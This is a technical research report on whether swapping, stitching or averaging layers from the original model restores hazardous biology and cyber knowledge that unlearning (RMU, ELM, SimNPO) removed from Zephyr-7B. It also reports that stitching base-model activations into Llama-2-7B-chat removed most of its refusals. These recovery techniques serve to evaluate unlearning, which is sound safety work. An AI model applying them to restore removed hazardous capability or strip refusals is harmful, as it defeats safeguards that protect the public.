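# Whether layers from a pre-unlearning model restore the hazardous knowledge that unlearning removed

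## What unlearning changes and what a hybrid model is

Machine unlearning refers to training methods that make a trained model stop showing chosen knowledge while leaving its other abilities alone. Computer scientists first developed it to comply with privacy rules such as the "right to be forgotten". Researchers now also use it to remove knowledge from language models that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The original model often remains available, and for several of the most studied unlearned models, anyone can download both versions and combine layers from each into a hybrid model. This report examines whether the removed knowledge returns in the hybrid.

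In published tests, replacing one or a few of an unlearned model's layers with the originals from before unlearning often restored most of the benchmark accuracy that unlearning had removed. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) put a single original layer into one unlearned model, and its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology rose from 30% to 63%, compared with 65% before unlearning. That result alone does not show that the unlearned model still held the knowledge, because the knowledge may have come from the original layer.

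In this report, the *original model* is the model before unlearning, the *unlearned model* is the same model after unlearning, and a *hybrid model* combines parts or weights of the two. The *donor* is the model that supplies layers or activations, and the *receiver* is the model they are inserted into.

### Blocks, the residual stream and the benchmarks

A standard transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. A block adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and a block can affect later blocks only through it. After the last block, an output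 layer turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each input, including the residual stream. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at some moment in training. The original and the unlearned model are two checkpoints of one model. They have the same number of blocks and use vectors of the same length, so a block from one fits into the other. Most of the work on this question uses Zephyr-7B, a small open model with 32 blocks. "Layer 6" below means the residual stream as it leaves block 6, counting from 1.

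Unlearning needs two collections of text. The forget set holds the material whose influence should go, and the retain set holds material on which the model should behave as before. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big]$$

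Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for its continuation. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain loss $\ell_r$ falls as it gets better on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. The methods differ mainly in their choice of $\ell_f$ and in which weights they update.

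Most researchers measure the outcome with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which avoids asking a model for anything dangerous. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing scores 25%. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. The questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous knowledge, and the experts removed whatever they judged sensitive. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions they had withheld as sensitive. It scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks knowledge a malicious user would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to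 put the facts together.

WMDP is usually paired with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 school, university and professional subjects. Without MMLU, a model that had forgotten everything would look like a success, because it would also score 25% on WMDP.

### How the main methods remove knowledge

Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ that a model assigns to a text. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, lowers that probability by minimizing the forget loss $\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. The forget loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability nears zero, so training has no natural stopping point and the damage can spread to everything else the model has learned.

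*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO as a repair. Preference training usually shows a model pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse ones and casts the forget set in that role:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is $1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ is a constant. This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the model moves away from the original. With $\beta=1$, the weight is about 0.18 for a text whose probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

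Fan and colleagues object to the yardstick. NPO measures success by distance from the original model, so it goes on pushing down texts that the original model barely knew, and spends too little effort on those it knew well. Their SimNPO drops the reference and divides by the length of the text instead:

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\gamma\right)$$

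where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin that users often set to zero. They report better forgetting than NPO with less damage elsewhere. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) disagrees about the damage: with no term to limit how far the model drifts, SimNPO often veered away from the original and lost much of its general ability, even with a retain loss. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO usually update the weights of all layers, and the SimNPO version of Zephyr-7B that appears in the hybrid experiments is of this kind.

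RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the residual stream. Li and colleagues introduced it together with WMDP. Write $h_u(t)$ for the unlearned model's residual stream at token $t$ and a chosen layer $\ell$, and $h_o(t)$ for the original model's at the same place. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\!\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_u(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\!\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_u(t)-h_o(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

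The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1 and a random direction, which RMU draws once before training and keeps fixed. Multiplying it by $c$ makes it much larger than a typical activation. The left-hand term pulls the stream toward this same large, meaningless vector on every token of hazardous text. The right-hand term keeps the stream on harmless text close to its value in the original model. Dividing by $|x|$, the number of tokens, stops long texts from dominating, and $\alpha$ sets how much the harmless text counts. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set because harmless text from the same fields as the hazardous text tended to reteach the unlearned material.

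They attribute the effect to size, since later layers have difficulty processing early activations that are too large. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe it as noise that floods the residual stream and makes the knowledge harder for the model to access. A non-random direction can have nearly the same effect. In a close variant of RMU on Zephyr-7B, a direction associated with truthfulness lowered WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 28.2%, compared with 25.6% for a random direction.

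RMU also changes very little of the model. Li and colleagues found that updating block $\ell$ and the two blocks before it was enough. In Zephyr-7B, these are blocks 6, 7 and 8. The released code changes only the matrices through which the MLPs in those blocks write to the residual stream. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, though the MMLU average hides large losses in introductory virology and computer security.

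ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) gives the model something definite to imitate. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, start from the observation that a model writes differently after "this text is by an expert in baking" than after "this text is by a novice in baking". Call the expert prefix $c_-$ and the novice prefix $c_+$. ELM builds a target distribution for the next token,

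$$P^{\text{erased}}(x_t|x_{<t}) \propto P_o(x_t|x_{<t})\left(\frac{P_o(x_t|c_+,x_{<t})}{P_o(x_t|c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $P_o$ comes from the original model and $\eta$ sets the strength. Tokens that a novice would be likelier to write gain probability and tokens typical of an expert lose it. Training then fits the unlearned model to this target on the forget set and to the original model's own predictions on the retain set, with an extra term that keeps smaller models fluent. The retain part is indispensable: when Gandikota and colleagues left it out, biology accuracy fell to 24.3% and MMLU fell with it, to 23.6%. With all the terms in place Zephyr-7B went from 64.4% to 29.7% on biology and kept 56.6% on MMLU, against 58.5% before.

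ELM changes the model through low-rank adapters, which are small corrections that training adds to existing weight matrices. In Zephyr-7B, these adapters are in blocks 5 to 8. (The RMU and ELM releases count blocks from 0, so their block numbers are one lower.) Gandikota and colleagues also found that, on hazardous text, RMU leaves activations of abnormal size in all the later layers, whereas ELM's activations return to normal by the middle of the model.

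Sharma and Trivedi tested the three public Zephyr-7B checkpoints on the same 1,273 WMDP biology questions:

| Model | Blocks that differ from the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | none | 65.0% |
| RMU | 6–8 | 30.3% |
| ELM | 5–8 | 24.2% |
| SimNPO | all 32 | 46.0% |

Scores for the same checkpoint vary by a few points between papers, probably because of differences in format and scoring. The 46.0% for SimNPO is a larger matter. That model had given up only about half of what it could have lost, so a hybrid made from it has less to regain. A recovery fraction puts such cases on one scale:

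$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. A hybrid that lifts RMU from 30.3% to 63% has a recovery fraction of about 94%. For SimNPO the same 63% would mean 89%.

### Swapping, stitching and averaging

A block swap replaces the weights of one or more blocks in the receiver with those of the same blocks in the donor. The result is an ordinary model file. If only block 6 comes from the donor, the receiver's blocks 1 to 5 compute the residual stream, the donor's block 6 takes that stream as input and adds its output to it, and the receiver's remaining blocks process the updated stream.

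Activation stitching leaves both files as they are and intervenes while the models run. Donor and receiver process the same text. After block $l$, the receiver's residual stream is thrown away, the donor's goes in its place, and the receiver finishes the computation. This sounds like a different operation from a swap, but when it happens at every token position it amounts to the same thing. Write $B_d^{(k)}$ and $B_r^{(k)}$ for block $k$ of the donor and of the receiver, and $L$ for the number of blocks. The donor's stream at layer $l$ is

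$$H_d^{(l)}(x) = B_d^{(l)}\circ\cdots\circ B_d^{(1)}(x)$$

and the stitched model applies the receiver's remaining blocks to it:

$$B_r^{(L)}\circ\cdots\circ B_r^{(l+1)}\big(H_d^{(l)}(x)\big) = B_r^{(L)}\circ\cdots\circ B_r^{(l+1)}\circ B_d^{(l)}\circ\cdots\circ B_d^{(1)}(x)$$

The right-hand side is a model made of the donor's blocks 1 to $l$ followed by the receiver's blocks $l+1$ to $L$. The table that turns tokens into vectors also comes from the donor, and the output layer comes from the receiver. The receiver's own lower blocks have no effect on the output, because they could influence the upper blocks only through the residual stream, which now comes from the donor.

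The condition about token positions matters because attention uses earlier tokens. If someone stitches only the prompt, each newly generated token still passes through the receiver's own lower blocks, and the equation no longer holds. Sharma and Trivedi tested the difference on refusals rather than unlearning. Llama-2-7B-chat, a model with safety training, kept refusing harmful requests when they stitched in activations from its untuned predecessor only at the prompt, but refusals fell to 3% when they stitched every position at layer 15.

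We can also use the equation to find which stitches are informative. RMU and the original model share blocks 1 to 5 and blocks 9 to 32. Stitching the original into RMU at layer 5 or below therefore rebuilds the RMU model exactly, and stitching at layer 8 or above rebuilds the original, so full recovery at layer 20 would be uninformative. Only layers 6 and 7 give a hybrid, and stitching at layer 6 makes the same model as swapping in the original block 6. For ELM, the informative layers are 5, 6 and 7. For SimNPO, all layers are informative because every block has changed.

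Merging combines the weights themselves. The plainest version is a point on the straight line between the two models,

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_o + t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

with $\theta_o$ for the original weights and $\theta_u$ for the unlearned ones. At $t=0.5$ this is their average. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, use this line to follow how behavior changes on the way from one model to the other. Another common recipe takes the weight change $\theta_u-\theta_o$, scales it and adds it to some model, perhaps along with the changes from other kinds of training. When that model is the original and there are no other changes, a scale between 0 and 1 lands on the same line.

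All of these hybrids fit one formula if each block $k$ gets its own mixing number:

$$\theta_k = (1-t_k)\,\theta_{o,k} + t_k\,\theta_{u,k}$$

A block swap sets every $t_k$ to 0 or 1. Stitching the original into the unlearned model at layer $l$ sets $t_k=0$ up to block $l$ and $t_k=1$ after it. Averaging uses the same $t_k$ for every block. Averaging still differs from the other two in practice, because it creates blocks that neither training run produced, while a swap or a stitch uses only blocks that already worked in one of the two models.

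### What "removed" can mean

Suppose a model is said to have unlearned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. In the weakest sense, this means only that the model no longer outputs the fact. Asked for the capital, it names Sydney or produces gibberish, or it scores 25%, which is chance level, on a set of similar four-choice questions. WMDP accuracy measures removal in this sense, so a model that still stored the answer but had learned to pick wrong letters would pass.

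A stronger claim is that the fact is no longer reachable inside the model, meaning that Canberra cannot be recovered from the activations while the model processes the question, even with modest adjustments to them. Researchers often test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the residual stream. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer of the RMU models, the probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than superficially hide the information. I would give this evidence only limited weight.

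A linear probe can detect only information that the activations encode linearly, and those activations come from a run in which the noise may already have overwhelmed the representation of the question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, which changes just three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Sharma and Trivedi later recovered part of the lost accuracy without using the original model.

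The strongest claim is that the weights no longer encode the fact in any form. Fan and colleagues use a model retrained from scratch without the forget set as their gold standard. Retraining a large model this way costs too much, which is why unlearning methods exist.

RMU and ELM give a reason to distinguish stored knowledge from reachable knowledge. In the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, 29 of the 32 blocks have the same weights as before, so they still store whatever they did about Canberra. If the fact was stored in block 15, RMU has only prevented that block from receiving a usable representation of a question about Australia. If it was stored in blocks 6 to 8, whose weights RMU changed, the new weights may have destroyed it.

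These cases are hard to tell apart because most methods of extracting the knowledge also add some. Gandikota and colleagues trained their ELM model on the forget set again, and its biology accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.2%. Some of that gain may be old knowledge resurfacing, and some may be new learning from the forget set, which contains the answers. Hybrids have the same problem. When an original block 6 brings RMU's accuracy back to 63%, the result is consistent with two explanations. The block may have kept noise from building up, so that later blocks could retrieve what they still stored, or it may have helped retrieve the answer and passed it up the residual stream.

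## Why layers from related models can work together

When the original model's block 6 replaces the RMU model's, the edited blocks 7 and 8 receive a residual stream unlike the one they were processing at the end of unlearning. The hybrid still scores almost as well as the original model. Its layers work together because they share a training history. Joining halves of two unrelated language models would almost certainly produce gibberish, even if their vectors had the same length. Most of the research on this concerns image networks. It explains fairly well why hybrids work at all, but bears only indirectly on whether removed knowledge comes back in them.

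### Stitching with a trained connector

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015 as a way to compare image networks. The method joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable layer, the connector. Only the connector learns. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, write the result as

$$h_{1,2} = g_2\circ s_{1,2}\circ f_1$$

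where $f_1$ is the early part of network 1, $g_2$ is the late part of network 2 and $s_{1,2}$ is the connector. They judge the hybrid by its excess error, meaning its error with the best possible connector minus the lowest error that a network of the second kind can reach by itself. If the excess is small, the early part of network 1 supplies what the late part of network 2 needs, give or take a transformation simple enough for the connector.

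Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak returned to the method in 2021 and, according to Insulla and colleagues, found that good networks have similar internal representations even when one learned from labeled data and the other from unlabeled data. Insulla and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the excess error. The limit depends on how closely the two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar, and it holds when there is a bound on how much the late part can magnify small changes.

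The connector is necessary because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose that in network A, neuron 1 is active for rivers and neuron 2 for cities, while in network B, which was trained separately, the order is reversed. Both networks work because each one's next layer has weights that fit its own order. If A's activations go into B's next layer, that layer processes rivers as cities and cities as rivers. A connector that swaps the two activations fixes the hybrid.

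Reordering neurons is the simplest way for equivalent representations to differ. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys measures that count two representations as equivalent if a rotation, a shift, a rescaling or any invertible linear transformation turns one into the other. One argument for this is that a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo the transformation without changing what the network computes. According to the survey, two models can also give similar outputs from dissimilar representations, so good performance by both models does not guarantee that their layers will work together.

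*Lost but not erased* (2026) splices layers between speech models with different training histories, and the spliced layers needed adjusting. After each splice, the researchers froze everything except the first and last fully connected portions of the spliced layers, and trained those for 2,000 steps to correct for rotations or shifts between the models.

A connector would make unlearning harder to study, because the hybrid could learn something from the connector's training data that neither parent model contributed. Hybrids of an original and an unlearned model usually don't use one.

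### Why a shared history can replace the connector

Unlearning starts from the original model's weights, so the two models begin with the same internal representations, and short training is unlikely to rearrange them. If neuron 1 was active for rivers before unlearning, it will probably still be active for rivers afterwards. No part of the loss rewards swapping its role with neuron 2's, and a swap would require large changes to many weights at once.

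This is plausible, but it needs to be tested by experiment. Sharma and Trivedi point out that fine-tuning gives a model's later blocks no training signal for handling the earlier checkpoint's activations. Their point applies only after the first steps of training, because the two models are identical at the start and the later blocks do receive the original activations. In principle, the hybrid could just as well keep the fine-tuned behavior or produce garbage.

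In one of the more careful tests, Laubrock (2026, *Represented but misread*) combined lower layers of base language models with upper layers of the same models after supervised fine-tuning, and vice versa, passing the residual stream on unchanged. The task was to judge whether a human or an AI wrote German texts. Before trusting the hybrids, he compared the two models' activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is 1 when two sets of activations for the same inputs have the same arrangement. At the positions of the text itself, CKA was between 0.97 and 0.999 for the three model families with released intermediate checkpoints. At the position where the answer forms, it was much lower, with medians of 0.65 to 0.85, and only 0.20 to 0.31 in Google's Gemma 3.

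High CKA scores are weaker evidence than they look. Laubrock notes that the score is biased upward when, as here, there are only 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions. CKA also stays the same if one set of activations is rotated, although most rotations would make a hybrid without a connector fail. The hybrids' performance is stronger evidence. They all wrote fluent text, and their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, stayed between 6.0 and 6.7 for Apertus and between 8.2 and 9.4 for OLMo 2.

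Fluent hybrids sometimes scored better or worse than both parents. Laubrock scores judgments by $d'$, which is 0 at chance and negative if the model ranks the texts in the wrong order. On summaries of textbook chapters, the base version of Apertus scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. A hybrid with eight fine-tuned layers below and base layers above scored −0.50, worse than either parent. A hybrid with only its first layer from the fine-tuned model scored 0.73, better than either. Six of 18 Apertus hybrids and four of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside their parents' range.

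As a control, Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints and tested the hybrids on judging whether factual statements are true, a task that fine-tuning had barely affected. No hybrid scored more than 0.08 outside its parents' range, so stitching does not disturb these models in general. Laubrock acknowledges a gap in this control. The models were good at judging facts but close to chance at judging authorship, and near chance a small disturbance can reorder many answers. The same caution applies to WMDP, where a successfully unlearned model scores near 25%, which is chance. A hybrid that scores two or three points higher may not have recovered any hazardous knowledge.

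Sharma and Trivedi tried to find out what the later blocks respond to. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat harmful requests and replaced its activations at layer 10 with various others. A language model labeled the 100 responses in each condition as refusal, compliance or degenerate text, such as gibberish or loops.

| What replaces the activation at layer 10 | Refuses | Complies | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
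| Nothing | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Base model's activation for the same prompt | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| Own activation plus noise as large as the difference between the models | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Own activation plus that difference, randomly rotated | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Base model's activation for unrelated text | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Base model's activation from layer 8, same prompt | 43% | 25% | 32% |

The difference between the two models' activations was large, at 1.02 times the length of the activation itself at layer 8 and 1.19 times at layer 16. Random noise of about that size left the refusals intact, while the real difference removed most of them. The later blocks evidently respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to most others, and the base model's activations differ along directions they respond to. The later blocks can process the base model's activations even though these are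 far from the ones they normally receive, so closeness is a poor explanation of why the layers work together.

The layers also fit together imperfectly. In five of the six pairs of base and aligned models that Sharma and Trivedi tested on harmful requests, at most 10% of the hybrids' responses were degenerate. For Llama-2-7B, 52% were, and most of the degeneration began about a third of the way up the network. Activations from a neighboring layer partly worked, which suggests that the coordinates of the residual stream change only gradually from block to block. The two models in each pair share a lineage, so the results don't show whether anything similar holds for models without a common ancestor.

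### Linear mode connectivity and the loss barrier

Researchers have studied the compatibility of networks in more detail by averaging their weights. Two trained networks have linear mode connectivity if every set of weights on the straight line between them performs about as well as the two ends. A "mode" here is simply a solution at which training has ended up. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, take from work by Frankle and colleagues in 2020:

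$$\max_{\lambda\in[0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two networks with about the same loss $\mathcal{L}$, and $\lambda$ marks a point on the line between them. Many papers use the error rate instead of the loss. If both networks misclassify 10% of the images and the network at the worst point between them misclassifies 60%, the barrier is 50 percentage points.

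The river and city neurons show why a barrier can arise. Halfway between networks A and B, each neuron is half a river detector and half a city detector, so the next layer can no longer separate rivers from cities. Averaging the networks fails for the same reason as stitching them without a connector.

Two ways to get connected networks are known. One is to branch them from a common checkpoint. In *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained standard image classifiers for 5 of 160 epochs (passes through the training data), made two copies of each, and trained each copy to the end on its own random ordering of the data. A larger network on harder images needed 14 shared epochs out of 90. A small network on handwritten digits needed no shared training, only the same random starting weights.

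The other way starts from networks with entirely separate histories and reorders the neurons of one to match the other. Ainsworth and colleagues did this in 2023 with a set of algorithms called Git Re-Basin. Weight matching looks for the reordering $\pi$ that brings the weights closest together,

$$\min_\pi \lVert\theta_A-\pi(\theta_B)\rVert^2$$

while activation matching looks for reorderings $P^{(\ell)}$ of each layer $\ell$ that bring the activations $H$ closest together:

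$$\min_\pi \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\big\lVert H_A^{(\ell)}-P^{(\ell)}H_B^{(\ell)}\big\rVert_F^2$$

Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change what the network computes, because the next layer's weights move with them. Matching networks this way works well mainly when they are much wider than normal. Ainsworth and colleagues needed 16 to 32 times the usual width, and Kiss and colleagues found that barriers stayed large at normal and double width even after matching. For transformers, Kiss and colleagues credit Theus and colleagues (2025) with the first demonstration, which required a broader class of transformations than reordering.

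Starting from the same weights is not always enough either. Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, trained pairs of small networks from identical random weights and varied one factor at a time. In networks with eight linear layers, plain gradient descent at a moderate learning rate produced a barrier of 0.06 percentage points, while Adam, on which most language model optimizers are based, produced one of 74 points. Harder data also raised the barriers, as did layers that reuse the same weights at many positions, which include attention layers. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training cut Adam's barrier from 2.86 points to 0.23 in a network with one hidden layer.

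Those networks diverged at random initialization, when a small perturbation can still lead training to a different solution. An original model and its unlearned version share far more training. Unlearning starts from the original's weights, leaves the original itself unchanged, and usually runs for a short time. RMU changes weights in only three blocks. The barrier between the two models on harmless text should therefore be low, but what happens to hazardous knowledge along the path between them depends on the unlearning method.

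### From averaged weights to the features of each layer

A low barrier says only that the final outputs are good. To see whether parts can be exchanged, it helps to know what happens inside, and Zhou and colleagues looked there. They call the activations at a layer its features, and found that when two networks have linear mode connectivity, averaging the weights approximately averages the features in nearly every layer:

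$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) \;\propto\; \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B)$$

Here $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ stands for the features at layer $\ell$ of a network with weights $\theta$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The sign $\propto$ allows a scaling factor, which was close to 1 in most cases. This property is called layerwise linear feature connectivity. It is surprising because a neural network is far from linear in its weights. The features of the two endpoint networks differed clearly when compared directly, so the result isn't explained by the networks being copies of each other.

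One layer is enough to show what has to be true for this to work. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the features that enter a layer in the two networks, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ the layer's weights. Suppose the averaging has worked so far, so that the averaged network's features are $\alpha h_A+(1-\alpha)h_B$. The layer multiplies them by its averaged weights. For the averaging to survive, the product should equal $\alpha W_Ah_A+(1-\alpha)W_Bh_B$, the average of what the two networks compute separately. Multiplying out gives

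$$\big(\alpha W_A+(1-\alpha)W_B\big)\big(\alpha h_A+(1-\alpha)h_B\big) - \big(\alpha W_Ah_A+(1-\alpha)W_Bh_B\big) = -\alpha(1-\alpha)(W_A-W_B)(h_A-h_B)$$

Constant terms that the layer adds make no difference, because they average exactly. The two sides agree for every $\alpha$ only if

$$(W_A-W_B)(h_A-h_B)=0$$

Zhou and colleagues call this commutativity. It means that $W_Ah_A+W_Bh_B=W_Ah_B+W_Bh_A$, so the two layers can exchange inputs without changing the sum of their outputs. Their networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, after each multiplication, so a second condition requires ReLU to act on the averaged values as if it were linear. Given both conditions, the argument proceeds layer by layer from the input, which is the same for both networks, to the output.

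Commutativity would be trivial if the two networks had the same weights or the same features, but Zhou and colleagues measured substantial differences in both. The product of these differences was negligible by comparison, which means that the difference in weights had little effect along the directions in which the features differed. For unconnected networks, the product was not negligible. The condition that this product be small also helps explain permutation matching, since weight matching shrinks $W_A-W_B$ and activation matching shrinks $h_A-h_B$.

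The product may vanish so readily because trained weight matrices and features are approximately low-rank, so they act mostly along relatively few directions. A low-rank matrix sends many inputs to zero. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why matching finds good reorderings in wide, fully trained networks but works less well in narrow or barely trained ones. Low rank is also consistent with the noise experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, in which a large random perturbation had almost no effect.

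ELM may not benefit from the same effect. Its adapters change the weights only by low-rank corrections, and a low-rank change will miss an arbitrary difference in features. But training chose those few directions on the forget set, so there is much less reason to expect the corrections to miss the difference that unlearning produced.

### Stitching without a connector in image networks

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues tested whether findings about averaging networks extend to stitching them. They took pairs of networks that had branched from a common start, joined the early layers of one directly to the late layers of the other at every possible point, and measured the error on test images.

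| Network and images | Errors of the two parents | Errors of the hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 1.9% and 1.77% | 1.92% to 2.69% |
| VGG-16, small color photographs | 6.87% and 7.1% | 6.88% to 11.84% |
| ResNet-20, small color photographs | 8.69% and 8.58% | 8.99% to 13.35% |

Zhou and colleagues write that the hybrids' error rates closely resemble the parents'. This is accurate for joints near the output but slightly overstates the similarity for some earlier ones. The worst VGG-16 hybrid makes about 70% more mistakes than its parents. Still, the photographs fall into ten classes, so a hybrid that guessed at random would be wrong about 90% of the time.

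From these results, Zhou and colleagues conclude that $W_Bh_A\approx W_Bh_B$, which is a stronger claim than commutativity. It means that network B's layer gives nearly the same output whichever network's features it receives. This may well be true for two classifiers that agree on almost every image. If it also held on a forget set, a hybrid that fed the original model's features into an unlearned layer would get nearly the same output as the unlearned model, and so would not restore the knowledge.

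Commutativity itself implies something different. Write $o$ for the original model and $u$ for the unlearned one. Rearranging the condition gives

$$W_uh_o-W_uh_u = W_o(h_o-h_u)$$

The left side is the change in the unlearned layer's output when original features replace its own. The right side is the original layer's response to the same difference. If the original layer passed an answer along, the unlearned layer does too. The two versions of the property are nearly interchangeable for a pair of good classifiers, but they lead to opposite predictions about recovery.

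### Why a forget set is different

The image experiments depend on both networks doing well on the same data, and the definition of the loss barrier requires the two networks to have roughly equal losses. An original model and its unlearned version meet that requirement on the retain set but not on the forget set, where unlearning is meant to raise the loss.

Zhou and colleagues prove that if an averaged network's outputs are the average of two networks' outputs, it is right whenever both networks are right. Its error is therefore at most the sum of their errors. This guarantee is useful for two classifiers with 2% error each, because it limits the averaged network's error to 4%. But on WMDP's biology questions, the original Zephyr-7B is wrong 35% of the time and the RMU model about 70%, so the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out. The proof doesn't cover the questions that matter here,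 which one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

The theorem also covers only simple networks with ReLU, while a transformer adds attention and rescales the residual stream before each part of a block uses it. Zhou and colleagues experimented on small image classifiers and left other kinds of tasks to later work. Their measurements therefore cannot show that commutativity holds between an original and an unlearned language model on hazardous text, and no experiment described here has measured it in that setting.

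The condition holds for any features in a block that has the same weights in both models, because $W_o-W_u$ is zero there. This covers 29 of the 32 blocks in RMU. On harmless text, RMU's retain term keeps the features at its target layer close to the original ones, so $h_o-h_u$ is small at that layer. This would explain why a hybrid can keep its general ability even if the edited blocks behave oddly on hazardous text. It is still unclear how an edited block processes original features on the forget set.

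### An example with two numbers

Suppose each layer has only two features, and the model is asked for the capital of Australia. The first feature carries the answer, Canberra, and the second indicates that the question is about capitals. In the original model, the features are $h_o=(1,1)$. Unlearning removes the answer, so in the unlearned model they are $h_u=(0,1)$. The difference, $h_o-h_u=(1,0)$, is the answer signal. The original next layer is the identity matrix, which passes both features on unchanged.

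Now let the unlearned next layer be

$$W_u=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This layer lowers the answer signal by 0.5 whenever the question is about capitals. The condition holds:

$$(W_o-W_u)(h_o-h_u)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The unlearned layer outputs $(-0.5,1)$ when it receives the unlearned model's features, and $(0.5,1)$ in a hybrid where it receives the original model's features. The answer signal in the hybrid is weaker than in the original model, but it is still present because the layer has learned to suppress a topic while still passing on the answer.

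Let the unlearned next layer be this one instead:

$$W_u=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Now $(W_o-W_u)(h_o-h_u)=(1,0)$, so the condition fails. The hybrid outputs $(0,1)$, the same as the unlearned model does with its own features. The original features contain the answer, but this layer has no weight that would pass it on.

Two more matrices show that the condition and recovery can come apart:

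| Unlearned next layer | Condition | Unlearned model's output | Hybrid's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | holds | $(-0.5,\,1)$ | $(0.5,\,1)$ |
| $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | fails | $(0,\,1)$ | $(0,\,1)$ |
| $\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | fails | $(0,\,1)$ | $(0.5,\,1)$ |
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | holds | $(-3,\,1)$ | $(-2,\,1)$ |

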